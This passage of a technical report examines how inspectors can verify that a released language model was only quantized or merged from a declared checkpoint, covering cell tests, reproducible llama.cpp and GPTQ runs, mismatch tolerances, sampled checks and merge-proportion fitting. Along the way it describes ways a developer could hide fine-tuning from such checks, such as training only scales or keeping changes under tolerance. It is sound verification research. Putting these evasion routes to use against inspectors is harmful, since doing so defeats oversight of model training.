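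More bits make the cell test more sensitive. With 8 bits the same range has 255 steps, each about 0.016 standard deviations, and the training in this example would change about 70% of the codes. A model's behavior can show a matching pattern. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reported that models fine-tuned to forget particular material behaved much the same after rounding to 8 bits, but tended to recover the material after rounding to 4 bits.

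Mishra and Mehreen (2026), in *QUAIL*, fine-tuned a Llama 2 7B model to forget news articles, which moved its weights by 0.0000297 on average and left 83% of them unchanged. With a 4-bit step of about 0.268, more than 99.9% of the codes stayed the same, compared with the 99.99% the formula predicts. *QUAIL* also states that any movement smaller than a step disappears. This is too strong, because a weight near the edge of its cell can cross it with a very small movement.

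That result depends on an unusually coarse quantization step. Mishra and Mehreen used one step for a whole matrix or the whole model, so a few extreme weights made the step larger for all the others. If giving each block of weights its own step reduced the step to 0.005, the same unlearning would change about 0.6% of the codes. An inspector could detect that only if honest files had almost no mismatches.

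### Mismatches in honest files

In practice, a few weights can fall outside their cells even when a model was only quantized. Liu and colleagues found that 0.61% of a model's original weights fell outside the cells of its own 4-bit version. This may be partly because their definition trims 1% from each side of a cell, and partly because some 4-bit formats round the scales after computing them.

In *Lost in the bf16 Cast*, Sahai, Raj and Srivastava (2026) studied the question in more detail on ternary models, whose codes can only be −1, 0 or 1. A weight gets a nonzero code if its size is more than half the average size in its matrix or row. They recomputed the codes for seven public releases in float32 from the developers' 16-bit weights. Between 0.83% and 1.77% of the codes differed from the released ones, although nobody had trained the models in between.

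The main cause was arithmetic precision. Two of the three developers had computed the codes in bfloat16, where many weights landed exactly on the threshold and the software rounded them to zero. When Sahai and colleagues used the developers' own arithmetic, they reproduced the codes of six releases exactly. They could not reproduce those of the seventh, Microsoft's BitNet b1.58 2B-4T, with any of the bfloat16 recipes they tried.

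These mismatches can outnumber the changes from training. Sahai and colleagues fine-tuned the small model BitCPM-CANN-0.5B on school mathematics problems with a low learning rate. The training changed 1.12 million of its 359 million codes, or 0.31%. The honest release of the same model had a mismatch of 1.67%, more than five times that share.

Ignoring weights near the edge of a cell wouldn't solve the problem, because light training also changes codes there. In a similar fine-tune of Falcon-E-1B, 91% of the codes that training made nonzero belonged to weights within a quarter of a bfloat16 gap of the threshold. Sahai and colleagues chose the low learning rate to study this effect and don't present it as typical.

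Exporting the model may undo training this light. When the fine-tuned BitCPM model was exported with its developer's software, conversion to bfloat16 reversed 95% of the code changes, and the share of problems it answered correctly in the required format fell from 36% to 0.4%. When the model was trained at a higher learning rate, the conversion reversed only 4% of the changes and accuracy hardly changed. A developer who wants hidden training to work therefore has some reason to train enough to leave more codes changed.

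An inspector who sees a mismatch of 1% should first repeat the test using the declared software's arithmetic. If the mismatch disappears, it came from the arithmetic. Reproducing the whole quantized file exactly would be stronger evidence that the model was only quantized.

### Quantizers that don't round to nearest

GPTQ, a widely used quantizer, is designed to preserve each matrix's outputs, even if that means larger errors in individual weights. It first runs the model on sample text to measure which inputs tend to occur together. It then rounds the matrix one column at a time and adjusts the remaining columns to offset the error so far, as *Post-Training Ternarization of Qwen3-4B Capability, Effective Bit Budget, Storage Compression, and Deployment* (2026) explains.

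Suppose a row has two weights, 0.24 and 0.33, whose inputs are always equal, and the step is 0.1. Only the sum of the weights, 0.57, affects the output. Rounding to nearest gives 0.2 and 0.3, which add up to 0.5. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0.2, adds the 0.04 error to the second, and rounds the resulting 0.37 to 0.4. This gives a sum of 0.6, which is closer to the original. But the parent's 0.33 now lies outside the cell of 0.4, which runs from 0.35 to 0.45, even though the model was only quantized.

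The formula for changed codes also applies to these adjustments, since they move weights before rounding. If GPTQ shifted weights by a fifth of a step on average, it would change about 20% of the codes, over three times as many as the fine-tune in the worked example. There doesn't seem to be a published count of how many codes GPTQ changes in a real model, so an inspector has no figure for quantization alone to compare a mismatch with.

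The size of the mismatches doesn't help much in telling quantization from fine-tuning. *Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) analyses a simplified GPTQ in which the adjustment moves a weight by at most one step and the final rounding moves it by at most another half step. A weight that was only quantized and then restored could therefore be 1.5 steps from its original value, much further than light training would move it.

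The inspector can check slightly more if the developer declares AdaRound, an older method. It learns from sample text whether to round each weight up or down, according to the comparison in *Product-Aware Deterministic Rounding for Quantized Matrix Multiplication* (2026). Each restored weight must therefore be one of the two allowed values on either side of the parent's weight. A file that breaks this rule contradicts the declaration. But a developer could fine-tune the model, round it to nearest and claim to have used AdaRound. If the training moved every weight by less than half a step, the file would still obey the rule, so passing is weak evidence that the model was only quantized.

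The plain cell test might still work on the first column that GPTQ rounds. *Rethinking Residual Errors in Compensation-based LLM Quantization* (2026) describes GPTQ as rounding each column from its value after all earlier adjustments. The first column has no earlier adjustments, so if the model was only quantized, the parent weights in that column should all lie in their cells. In a matrix with 4,096 rows, the training in the worked example would push about 240 of them out. Nobody appears to have tried this, and the inspector would need to know which column the software rounded first.

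For the remaining columns, the inspector has to repeat the quantization with the same sample text and settings. The Qwen3-4B experiment, for instance, used 64 samples of 2,048 tokens each from a Wikipedia dataset, with particular block sizes and a damping value. A declaration that lists only "GPTQ, 4 bits" omits these details.

### When the parent is already on a grid

So far the parent's weights could lie anywhere in their cells, but this isn't true if the parent is itself a quantized model. A well-known case is Miqu, which Zhu and colleagues linked to Llama 2 70B. It appeared online in early 2024, and Mistral's chief executive confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a quantized copy of an old Mistral model, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*.

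A Hugging Face user called 152334H converted the 5-bit version back to 16 bits, and the page for the converted file lists 25 fine-tunes and 50 merges built on it. Their declared parent looks like an ordinary 16-bit checkpoint, but its weights lie on a 5-bit grid. Traces of that grid in a descendant therefore don't prove that its developer quantized anything.

ShinojiResearch's *Senku 70B Full* is one of the fine-tunes. Its developer trained a rank-32 LoRA update on the restored Miqu, added it to the weights and saved the result in 16 bits. Weights that the update changed should no longer lie on Miqu's grid, so a claim that Senku was just a restored copy would fail. Subtracting the restored Miqu from Senku also gives a cleaner result than usual, because both files contain the same 5-bit rounding errors. These cancel, leaving the trained update plus a little 16-bit rounding.

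Quantizing a model like Senku again, on the parent's own grid, can erase the training. Every parent weight is already a grid value, so if the grid is evenly spaced, any weight that training moved by less than half a step rounds back to its original value. In the worked example, half a step is almost seven times the typical movement, so almost no codes would change, whereas 6% would change with an ordinary parent.

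Li, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned an NVFP4 version of Llama 3.1 8B to classify bank customers' questions, which raised its accuracy from 49% to 93%. After they added the LoRA update to the weights and rounded the result to the nearest NVFP4 values, accuracy fell to 56%. If the codes and scales of two NVFP4 files match completely, the files store identical weights, and no fine-tuning can have survived in those matrices.

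Training can survive rounding if the developer prepares for it. When Li, Wang and colleagues rounded the weights to the grid throughout training, the final model kept its accuracy, and 7.4% to 8.0% of its bytes differed from the parent's, depending on the task. Each byte holds two codes, so about 4% of the codes changed if the changes were independent. The amount of training also matters. Liu and colleagues trained 4-bit models without limiting how far the weights could move, and the share of weights that left their cells ranged from 0.21% in a run that learned almost nothing to 11.26% in one that had started to damage the model's general performance.

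Leaked models are no longer the only parent models whose weights already lie on a quantization grid. Li, Wang and colleagues also worked with gpt-oss-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which use MXFP4 natively. On these models, rounding after fine-tuning reduced accuracy on the classification tasks by only 0.8 to 3.6 percentage points. MXFP4 scales are powers of two, and in some blocks the trained update was enough to make the quantizer choose a different scale.

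### Numbers outside the codes

The scales need their own check even if every code matches. Liu and Tsai note that changing a code moves one weight by at least a step, while a small change to a scale moves every weight in the block by less than a step. Li, Wang and colleagues trained only the scales of their Llama model. Accuracy on the bank questions rose to 94%, although the codes in all 224 adapted matrices stayed identical to the parent's.

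If the declared quantizer sets each scale from the largest weight in the block, the inspector can recompute the scales from the parent's weights. If the quantizer searches for the best scale, the stored scale should give a rounding error close to the smallest possible for the parent's weights. The inspector can check this, and a scale that was trained may fail the check.

Quantizers also tend to leave some parts of a model in 16 bits, such as the normalization weights and sometimes the embedding tables. These parts should match the parent exactly, apart from any declared change of format. In one experiment by Sahai and colleagues, fine-tuning BitNet 2B-4T in bfloat16 changed none of its ternary codes, because the updates were too small to register in the weights behind them. The share of mathematics problems it answered correctly in the required format still rose by 56 percentage points.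 Most of that gain probably came from learning the format, since accuracy rose by only about 5 points when any final number counted as the answer. Because no codes changed, the improvement must have come from the scales or from the parts of the model that have no codes.

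## Re-running the declared quantization

An inspector who knows how the developer made the file can quantize the declared parent again in the same way and compare the results, which is more direct than checking the codes and scales for signs of training. If the software always produces the same output from the same inputs, an accurate declaration reproduces the file exactly, so a single differing bit shows that the declaration is wrong and no threshold is needed. The comparison also covers the scales and the parts left in 16 bits, and it works for quantizers like GPTQ that move weights out of their cells even without fine-tuning.

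A match is easier to interpret than a mismatch. Two files won't agree on billions of bits by accident, so if re-running the quantization on the March checkpoint reproduces the June file, no training from the months between survives in that file. A mismatch could come from training, but it could also come from the wrong software release or a missing setting, and most of the inspector's work is ruling out these innocent causes.

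### What the developer has to declare

The table lists the inputs an inspector needs to reproduce a GGUF file. It is based on those Liu and Tsai identified when they tried to reproduce published files. A tensor is a matrix or list of weights that the file stores as one unit.

| Item | Example | If the declaration omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Source weights | Hash of the March checkpoint | No re-run is possible |
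| Recipe, meaning the format of each tensor | Most tensors in 4 bits, some in 6 | Read it from the observed file's header |
| Importance matrix | The file itself, with its hash | Recomputing it may not give the same numbers |
| Software release | llama.cpp b9222 | Try several releases |
| Build settings | Compiler and its arithmetic options | Try the common ones |
| Processor type | x86 or Arm | Try both |

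The name of a format does not fully specify how a model was quantized. "Q4_K_M", a popular choice, is a preset that mixes formats and averages 4.9 bits per weight on Llama 3.1 8B. The manual for llama.cpp's *quantize* tool lists many ways to depart from a preset. One of its examples uses Q4_K_M but stores the key matrices of odd-numbered layers in 5 bits and the query matrices of even-numbered layers in 3. Other options apply the importance matrix to only some tensors, accept an already quantized source, or remove whole layers. A developer who used any of these could still say the model was "only quantized", so the declaration should include the exact command.

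The re-run doesn't need a GPU, since llama.cpp can quantize on a CPU. But according to the manual, the tool loads the whole model into memory, which takes about 281 GB for Llama 3.1 70B.

### Trying it on published files

In August 2026 Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, excluding two that contained no GGUF weights. None of the remaining 198 recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the quantization. GGUF has no field for the compiler, processor or build settings, and the developers' written descriptions (model cards) didn't give them either. Nineteen cards named the llama.cpp release, 18 of them because two publishers include it in their standard template.

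The source weights and any importance matrix were easier to find. Liu and Tsai count 148 repositories for which both are public, but for a fine-tuned model they accept its parent's weights, which are the wrong source. The count falls to 111 if the repository itself must contain a full-precision file.

The zero reflects what publishers write down, and many of the files may still be reproducible. To test this, Liu and Tsai chose four repositories from one publisher, bartowski, who discloses more than most. Each repository contains a full-precision file, the importance matrix, a 4-bit Q4_K_M file and an 8-bit Q8_0 file, and each card names the release. The table shows how many tensors matched bit for bit on an x86 processor.

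| Model | Format | Matching, using the model card | Matching, with the recipe added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Q4_K_M | 260 of 335 | 335 of 335 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Q8_0 | 299 of 335 | 335 of 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Q4_K_M | 260 of 335 | 335 of 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Q8_0 | 299 of 335 | 335 of 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Q4_K_M | 341 of 441 | 441 of 441 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Q8_0 | 393 of 441 | 441 of 441 |
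| Qwen2.5-7B | Q8_0 | 339 of 339 | Not needed |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q4_K_M | 170 of 339 | Not needed |

The model cards omitted two settings. The first was the recipe, which sets the number of bits for each tensor. For the Qwen3.5 models, the publisher had kept some tensors in 32 bits and stored others in 5, 6 or 8. The second was a compiler option for arithmetic, whose default was correct on x86 but not on Arm. With both settings supplied, seven of the eight files matched completely on x86 and five did on Arm. Two of the three Arm failures were harmless. In each, one tensor contained blocks of zeros that the two processors stored as different codes with the same value, so an inspector should compare the restored weights as well as the bytes.

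The recipe matters for other files too. Liu and Tsai reproduced none of the 0.8B repository's 23 quantized versions from the format's name alone, but all 23 with the recipe. For a Q4_K_M file of IBM's Granite 4.2 3B, using the recipe raised the number of matching tensors from 263 of 363 to all 363. An inspector can copy the recipe from the observed file's header, so it matters little if a developer forgets to declare it.

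The publisher of the remaining file, the 4-bit Qwen2.5-7B, used an older llama.cpp release, which adapts its arithmetic to the processor of the machine that compiles it. Liu and Tsai tried six builds (compiled copies of the program), and the best reproduced about half of the tensors. A smaller model from the same release gave three different outputs in four re-runs, none of which matched the published file. An inspector who treated every mismatch as a violation would have accused the publisher, even though nothing suggests that anyone trained these models secretly.

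Even a successful re-run may not produce an identical file, because llama.cpp writes the importance matrix's file path into the output, and that path will differ on the inspector's machine. Liu and Tsai therefore compared hashes of only the tensors.

### The importance matrix

An inspector can try to recompute the importance matrix from the developer's sample text, using the tool that comes with llama.cpp. Liu and Tsai tried this for Qwen3.5-0.8B with the text linked from its model card. The new matrix had the right structure, but none of its 186 sets of values matched the published ones exactly, and the typical difference was about 0.005%. Results from an Arm and an x86 processor also differed, by about 0.002%.

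These tiny differences changed 141 of the 335 tensors when Liu and Tsai quantized the model again with the recomputed matrix, using settings that otherwise reproduced the published file bit for bit. The inspector therefore needs the developer's own matrix, with a hash recorded at the time of quantization.

An inspector who uses the developer's matrix has to trust a file that the developer made. Liu and Tsai note that a re-run shows which matrix went into the quantization but doesn't show that the matrix is harmless. The inspector can still check where the matrix came from by recomputing it from the declared model and text. If the two versions differ by a few thousandths of a percent, the developer's probably came from that model and text. A much larger gap needs an explanation, and one possibility is that the developer computed the matrix from a model that had already had further training.

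### How rounding changes a scale

The compiler option that mattered on Arm controls how the processor multiplies and adds. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so they round after each operation. Many processors can also multiply and add in a single instruction, called fused multiply-add, which rounds once instead of twice, according to NVIDIA's guide to floating-point arithmetic.

This can change a whole block of weights, because the quantizer tries several scales and keeps the one with the smallest total squared error. Take a block with two weights and a program that keeps three significant digits. The first scale leaves errors of 1.28 and 0, so its total is 1.28² = 1.6384, which rounds to 1.64. The second scale leaves errors of 0.351 and 1.23. The square of 0.351 rounds to 0.123, and the program then has to add 1.23², which is 1.5129:

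- With two roundings, 1.5129 becomes 1.51. Adding 0.123 gives 1.633, which rounds to 1.63. This is below 1.64, so the program switches to the second scale.
- With one rounding, 1.5129 + 0.123 = 1.6359, which rounds to 1.64. This ties with the first scale, so the program keeps it.

The two versions then store different scales for the block, and some weights may get different codes too. Real quantizers keep about seven digits, so such near-ties are uncommon, but they can still occur among a model's millions of blocks.

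Liu and Tsai quantized the same 1.5-billion-weight model on an Arm and an x86 machine with default settings. The two machines produced different files in three of the four formats. The files matched in the fourth, Q8_0, which doesn't search for a scale. After they switched off fused multiply-add, the files matched in all four formats. On a single machine, the same build produced identical files in all ten repeats of each of 16 combinations.

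The arithmetic depends on the compiler as well as the processor. Arm's *Precision and floating-point instruction considerations* gives an example in which the GNU compiler on Ubuntu 24.04 doesn't use the fused instruction and the result matches x86. It warns that such cases may change in later compiler versions, and recommends the option that Liu and Tsai used to switch fusing off.

This option barely reduces quality. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 10.750 without fused multiply-add and 10.744 with it, a difference within the measurement error. A contributor has proposed making the option standard in llama.cpp, but the project hadn't adopted the proposal by September 2026. A treaty could require developers to quantize new models this way, but that wouldn't help with files that already exist.

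### When honest re-runs differ

If the inspector can't reproduce the developer's build, some mismatch is unavoidable, so the inspector needs a tolerance. Liu and Tsai measured how far honest files differ, mostly using 4-bit copies of the same 1.5-billion-weight model. They divided each difference by the standard deviation of the weights in its tensor. An Arm build with fused multiply-add and one without produced files that differed in 0.22% of the weights, typically by 0.014 standard deviations. These small shifts come from slightly different scales. Changing a code by one step moves a weight much further, about 0.27 standard deviations, which agrees with the step calculated earlier for a bell curve.

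To separate the two, Liu and Tsai counted only weights that differed by more than 0.1 standard deviations.

| Honest files compared | Weights differing by more than 0.1 standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Arm builds with and without fused multiply-add | 0.018% |
| With an importance matrix | 0.034% |
| x86 build adapted to its own processor, against the reference build | 0.13% to 0.19% |
| Published file against a re-run | 0.13% |

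They then took honest re-runs and changed randomly chosen codes by one step to find the smallest share of changed codes their test could reliably detect. With the most similar builds, this floor was 0.02% of the weights. An inspector who doesn't know which build the developer used must allow for the largest difference between honest re-runs, which raises the floor to about 0.2%. The model has 1.1 billion weights in the main 4-bit format, so roughly two million one-step changes could pass as ordinary differences between builds. If the inspector knows which two builds are involved but can't recreate the developer's, the number falls to about 200,000.

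Liu and Tsai set the tolerance with only five pairs of honest files and checked it on one more, the published file in the table. They also found that the share of bytes that differ between builds grows with model size, from 1.5 to 14 billion weights. A limit of 0.2% could therefore wrongly flag honest copies of a larger model, and inspectors would need to measure honest differences again for each size and format.

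Counting changes also misses a handful of very large ones, so Liu and Tsai added a test for the largest single difference. In files with no hidden changes, that difference never exceeded 2.36 standard deviations. But they found targeted changes that alter a model's answers and that none of their statistics detect, so they recommend exact re-running and don't offer the statistics as a defence.

### How small a hidden fine-tune would have to be

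Liu and Tsai tested their statistics on artificial edits and not on fine-tuned models, but the formula for changed codes (mean movement divided by step) gives an idea of what training could hide within this tolerance. For a share below 0.2% with a step of 0.27 standard deviations, the mean movement has to stay below

0.002 × 0.27 ≈ 0.0005 standard deviations.

If the movements follow a bell curve, this is a relative change of about 0.07%. The change in Nous-Hermes was 2%, about thirty times as large. Even the unlearning run by Mishra and Mehreen would change three times as many codes as the tolerance allows if the step were 0.005, and the run by Liu and colleagues that learned almost nothing would be at the limit. Ordinary fine-tuning would therefore usually exceed a tolerance of 0.2%.

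The margin is smaller with very coarse formats. For example, the light fine-tune of BitCPM by Sahai and colleagues changed only 0.31% of the codes. Legitimate differences between builds also use up part of the tolerance. If two builds disagree on 0.13% of the weights, only about 0.07% is left for hidden training.

An inspector might do better by using the scales. Fine-tuning before quantization changes the weights from which the quantizer computes each scale, so it should slightly change the scales of many blocks even where no code changes. Between the two Arm builds, 99.78% of the weights were exactly equal, so the share of weights that differ at all could reveal a fine-tune too light to change many codes. This would need to be tested on real fine-tuned models, and with builds that agree less closely.

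### Checking a sample of blocks

When exact re-running is possible, the inspector may not need to repeat all of it. GGUF files group weights into superblocks of 256, and the inspector can quantize a random sample of these again. Suppose m of the N superblocks in a file are wrong and the inspector checks k of them. Each check misses the wrong ones with a probability of 1 − m/N, or slightly less once some superblocks have been drawn. The chance of missing them k times in a row is at most (1 − m/N)ᵏ, which is no more than exp(−km/N). So

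probability of detection ≥ 1 − exp(−km/N).

A model with seven billion weights has about 27 million superblocks. If someone has altered 100 of them, Liu and Tsai calculate that checking about 810,000, or 3% of the model, gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. Finding rarer changes requires more checks, so they prefer a full re-run whenever possible.

Fine-tuning is much easier to catch this way because it usually spreads over the whole model. If it changes 0.2% of the codes at random, about 60% of superblocks (0.998²⁵⁶) will have no changed code. The other 40% will be wrong, and the formula gives a 95% chance of detection after eight checks. A developer could train just one layer, so the inspector should take a separate sample from each tensor. The calculation holds only if honest re-runs match exactly, because honest superblocks will also fail if builds differ.

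Sampling could be useful if a developer refuses to hand over the complete weights. The developer would first commit to the quantized file by publishing a hash built from the hashes of all its superblocks, then reveal only the superblocks the inspector picks. Each one needs about 800 bytes of extra hashes to prove that it belongs to the file. The inspector also needs proof that the matching source weights are genuine. Checking them against an ordinary hash of the March checkpoint requires the whole file, which is about 14 GB for this model. So the developer would have to commit to the source weights block by block as well, preferably in March.

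### GPTQ and AWQ

Liu and Tsai didn't test quantizers that run on GPUs, such as GPTQ. Helcig, Killian and Alistarh (2026) partly fill this gap with a small experiment in *SHq*, a paper on choosing the allowed values for quantized weights. They quantized Qwen3-8B to 3 bits with GPTQ. Repeating the run on the same type of GPU with the same code and inputs gave a bit-for-bit identical result, even a week later. On a different type of GPU, 41% to 42% of the weights changed.

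The order of additions alone can cause this. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and then the total is 1.01. GPUs split long sums into parts, and different types split them differently. When Helcig and colleagues kept the same type of GPU and changed only a setting that reorders the sums, about as many weights changed. GPTQ probably amplifies these differences, because one changed code affects later weights in the same row.

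The different versions were about equally good. Helcig and colleagues measured how much each one's predictions differed from the original model's, and the results mostly varied by less than 2% between versions. A developer therefore has no reason to prefer one version, and an inspector can't tell from quality which GPU produced a file.

Counting changed weights can't reveal hidden training if the re-run uses a different type of GPU from the original. In this experiment, changing the hardware altered far more 4-bit codes than the roughly 6% changed by the fine-tune in the worked example. Re-running GPTQ with the same GPU type and settings could be as decisive as re-running llama.cpp, but the declaration would have to name the GPU type and the settings that affect the order of the sums, as well as the sample text. The evidence is thin because it covers only one model at one bit width with one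 version of the software.

No comparable test seems to exist for re-running AWQ, which uses sample text to find important weights and rescales them before rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) studied whether running finished models gives repeatable results. An AWQ version of Qwen3-8B gave identical results each time when the GPU type and software stayed the same. A GPTQ version did too with one piece of GPU code, but repeated runs diverged with another. Repeatable running is a good sign because AWQ runs the original model on the sample text before quantizing it, but it doesn't prove that the quantization is repeatable.

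If nobody can repeat a quantization, Liu and Tsai suggest attestation as a fallback. A secure processor signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs, and the inspector checks the signature. The attestation has to be set up when the quantization runs, so it can't settle a dispute about a file that a developer already made without it.

### Where the source weights came from

A re-run checks only the step from the source weights to the quantized file. If the developer names weights that already had hidden training as the source, the re-run will still match perfectly. The inspector therefore has to start from the March checkpoint itself, using either a copy saved in March or weights that match a hash recorded then.

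GGUF publishers first convert the model to a full-precision GGUF file and then quantize that file. An inspector who accepts the intermediate file as the source has checked only the second step, and training could have taken place before it. The inspector therefore needs to re-run the conversion too. Liu and Tsai did this for one repository of a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model and reproduced the published 16-bit file bit for bit from the original developer's checkpoint.

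Confirming both steps verifies only what happened after March. If the March checkpoint came from an undeclared training run, every re-run that starts from it will still match.

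## Testing a claim that the model was only merged

In the March and June example, the developer might instead say that June is a merge of March with other models. The inspector then has to find out whether combining the declared models accounts for all of June's weights. People have used mergekit, a popular merging tool from the company Arcee, to produce thousands of models, according to *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024).

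### How the methods combine weights

Linear averaging multiplies each model's weights by a proportion and adds the results:

W = Σ αᵢWᵢ, where Σ αᵢ = 1.

By default, mergekit rescales the proportions so that they add up to one, according to an older copy of its manual on GitHub. So a recipe that lists 0.6 and 0.6 produces an even average.

Task arithmetic adds task vectors, τᵢ = Wᵢ − B, to a base model B:

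W = B + Σ λᵢτᵢ = (1 − Σ λᵢ)B + Σ λᵢWᵢ.

The second form is also an average, in which the base's share is one minus the sum of the other proportions. With proportions of 0.6 and 0.7, for example, the base's share is −0.3. If the proportions add up to one, the base drops out, and *MergePrint* (2024) writes ordinary weighted averaging this way.

Spherical interpolation, or slerp, combines two models along an arc instead of a straight line. *Fine, I'll Merge It Myself* (2025) gives the formula

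W = [sin((1 − t)ω) / sin ω] · W₁ + [sin(tω) / sin ω] · W₂,

where t runs from 0 to 1 and ω is the angle between the two lists of weights. For models fine-tuned from the same base, the arc is almost straight. If two parents each moved 2% from the base in unrelated directions, ω is about 0.028 radians, and halfway between them both coefficients are 0.50005 instead of 0.5. The result differs from a plain average by only 0.01% of the weights' size. *SimMerge* (2026) describes a version that first scales both models to the same length, so an inspector needs to know which one the developer used.

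TIES tries to stop the parents' changes from cancelling each other out. *MedSAMix* (2025) describes three steps:

1. Keep only the largest changes in each task vector and set the rest to zero.
2. At each position, add up the remaining changes and note the sign of the total.
3. Average only the changes that have this sign, multiply the average by λ and add it to the base.

If two parent models have task vectors (0.04, −0.03, 0.01, 0.002) and (0.02, 0.05, −0.01, 0.003), keeping the largest half of each by magnitude leaves (0.04, −0.03, 0, 0) and (0.02, 0.05, 0, 0). The totals at the first two positions are positive, so TIES averages 0.04 and 0.02 at the first position but uses only 0.05 at the second. With λ = 1, the merged change is (0.03, 0.05, 0, 0). No single pair of proportions gives this result, because the first weight is an even mix and the second comes entirely from one parent.

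DARE drops each change with probability p and divides the remaining changes by 1 − p to compensate. In mergekit the user sets the density, which is the share of changes kept, or 1 − p. With a density of 0.6, a change of 0.03 becomes 0.05 six times out of ten and 0 otherwise, so the average is still 0.03. The method "dare_ties" drops changes at random and then applies the sign rule from TIES.

Only linear averaging and task arithmetic are exactly linear in the parents' weights, with fixed coefficients. Slerp comes very close for related models. DARE is linear on average, so a linear fit still finds the right proportions, as Bin Adil and Aamir argue. They argue the same for TIES, but TIES has no randomness to average out. If TIES merges two unrelated task vectors of equal size, with normally distributed changes and no trimming, a linear fit gives each a coefficient of about 0.66 instead of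 0.5, because TIES keeps the larger change in full wherever the signs conflict.

### Working out the proportions

An inspector who knows the parents can estimate the proportions by least squares, which finds the coefficients that bring the mixture closest to the observed weights. This works badly on the raw weights. The two parents in the slerp example have a cosine of 0.9996, so the least-squares equations have a matrix with rows (1, 0.9996) and (0.9996, 1). Its singular values are 1.9996 and 0.0004, a ratio of about 5,000, and small numerical errors can grow by that factor. Bin Adil and Aamir report that such a fit returns noise in practice.

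The solution is to require that the coefficients add up to one. Let the base have the coefficient 1 − Σ αᵢ, as in task arithmetic. Then

W = (1 − Σ αᵢ)B + Σ αᵢWᵢ,

and subtracting B from both sides gives

W − B = Σ αᵢ(Wᵢ − B), or Δ = Σ αᵢτᵢ.

The large part that all the models share has disappeared. What remains is a regression of the weight difference on the task vectors. If the task vectors are at right angles, each coefficient is simply

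αᵢ = ⟨Δ, τᵢ⟩ / ‖τᵢ‖².

For example, if the task vectors are (0.02, 0) and (0, 0.02) and the weight difference is (0.012, 0.008), the proportions are 0.6 and 0.4. An inspector without the base model can subtract one of the parents instead.

The task vectors of separate fine-tuning runs are often nearly at right angles to each other. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of models trained separately by reinforcement learning from the same starting point, and found that the two models' weight changes were almost at right angles in nearly every layer.

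### Results from modelDNA

Bin Adil and Aamir built this regression into modelDNA. The tool reads 32 blocks of 16,384 weights from each matrix, at positions that depend only on a fixed seed and the matrix's role, layer and size. This sample, the model's fingerprint, requires downloading 100 to 300 MB for a model whose full file is about 15 GB. The tool reads the same positions in every model of the same shape, so if a merged model is 60% one parent and 40% another, its fingerprint is the same mixture of their fingerprints.

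Bin Adil and Aamir tried the method on three public models descended from Mistral 7B and published the results in July 2026.

| Model | Published origin | Fitted proportions | Tool's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralPipe-7B | Slerp of two models, with proportions that vary by layer | 0.644 and 0.356 overall | Merge |
| Monarch-7B | dare_ties with 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 | 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291 | Ambiguous |
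| AlphaMonarch-7B | Descendant of Monarch | 1.000 for Monarch, about 0 for two decoys | Single parent |

The NeuralPipe result is the most detailed. According to Hugging Face's *NeuralPipe-7B*, the share of the parent NeuralHermes in the attention matrices starts at 0 in the first layer, passes through 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7, and ends at 1 in the last. The feed-forward matrices follow the opposite curve. Bin Adil and Aamir fitted each layer separately, and their fitted shares had a correlation of 0.999 with the published curve for attention and 0.970 for the feed-forward matrices. The main feed-forward error was in the first layer, where the two parents are almost identical and any proportions would fit.

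For Monarch, the fitted proportions were within 0.011 of the published ones, although dare_ties isn't linear. The task vectors of two of its three parents had a correlation of 0.987, so their signs would rarely have conflicted, which may have helped the fit. The method may not work as well for a TIES merge of unrelated parents.

This evidence is thin because the tool's makers wrote and published the report themselves, and it covers only three models from one family. Its code and fingerprints are public, so others can repeat the calculations, but nobody else seems to have published a test of recovering merge proportions from weights.

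Independent studies have dealt with the easier problem of identifying a merged model's parents. *AttnDiff* (2026) compared the weights of a merged model with those of its three parents and found cosines of 0.9992, 0.9990 and 0.9989. These figures link the model to all three parents but give little idea of the proportions in which they were merged. *REEF* (2024) also identified the parents of merged models, by comparing the numbers that models compute internally while processing text. Horwitz and colleagues averaged pairs of vision models, fine-tuned each average five times, and still identified both parents in every case. Because parents can remain identifiable after fine-tuning, identifying them doesn't show that a model was only merged.

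### When "merge" doesn't mean only a merge

The fit always returns some proportions, even for a model that nobody merged, so modelDNA needs a way to decide whether a mixture is a good explanation. A high cosine between the mixture and the observed model doesn't help, since almost any mixture of related models has one. Bin Adil and Aamir instead measure how much the residual shrinks when the tool uses a mixture instead of the best single parent:

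shrink = 1 − (residual of the mixture) / (residual of the best single parent).

An exact merge reportedly scores near 1, and a merge followed by fine-tuning scores about 0.4. A sibling of the candidates that is not a merge scores about 0.25. To avoid labeling such siblings as merges, the tool requires a score of at least 0.30.

Geometry can produce exactly the sibling's 0.25, which Bin Adil and Aamir attribute to chance. Put the base at (0, 0, 0), the observed model at (1, 0, 0) and two unrelated siblings at (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The squared distance from the observed model is 2 to either sibling and 1.5 to the point halfway between them, which is 25% less. An inspector can avoid this false signal by including the base among the candidates. The base is at a squared distance of 1, and mixing in the siblings doesn't reduce it.

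The threshold of 0.30 separates merges from siblings, and a merge that was later fine-tuned also falls on the "merge" side. The label therefore means that the model contains a merge, but it does not rule out later fine-tuning.

To see how much hidden training could go undetected, suppose two task vectors are at right angles and each is 2% of the size of the base's weights. The developer merges them in proportions 0.6 and 0.4, which moves the weights by 1.2% in one direction and 0.8% in the other. The developer then secretly trains the merged model, adding a change of 0.5% at right angles to both. The inspector's fit still gives 0.6 and 0.4, and the hidden change ends up in the residual.

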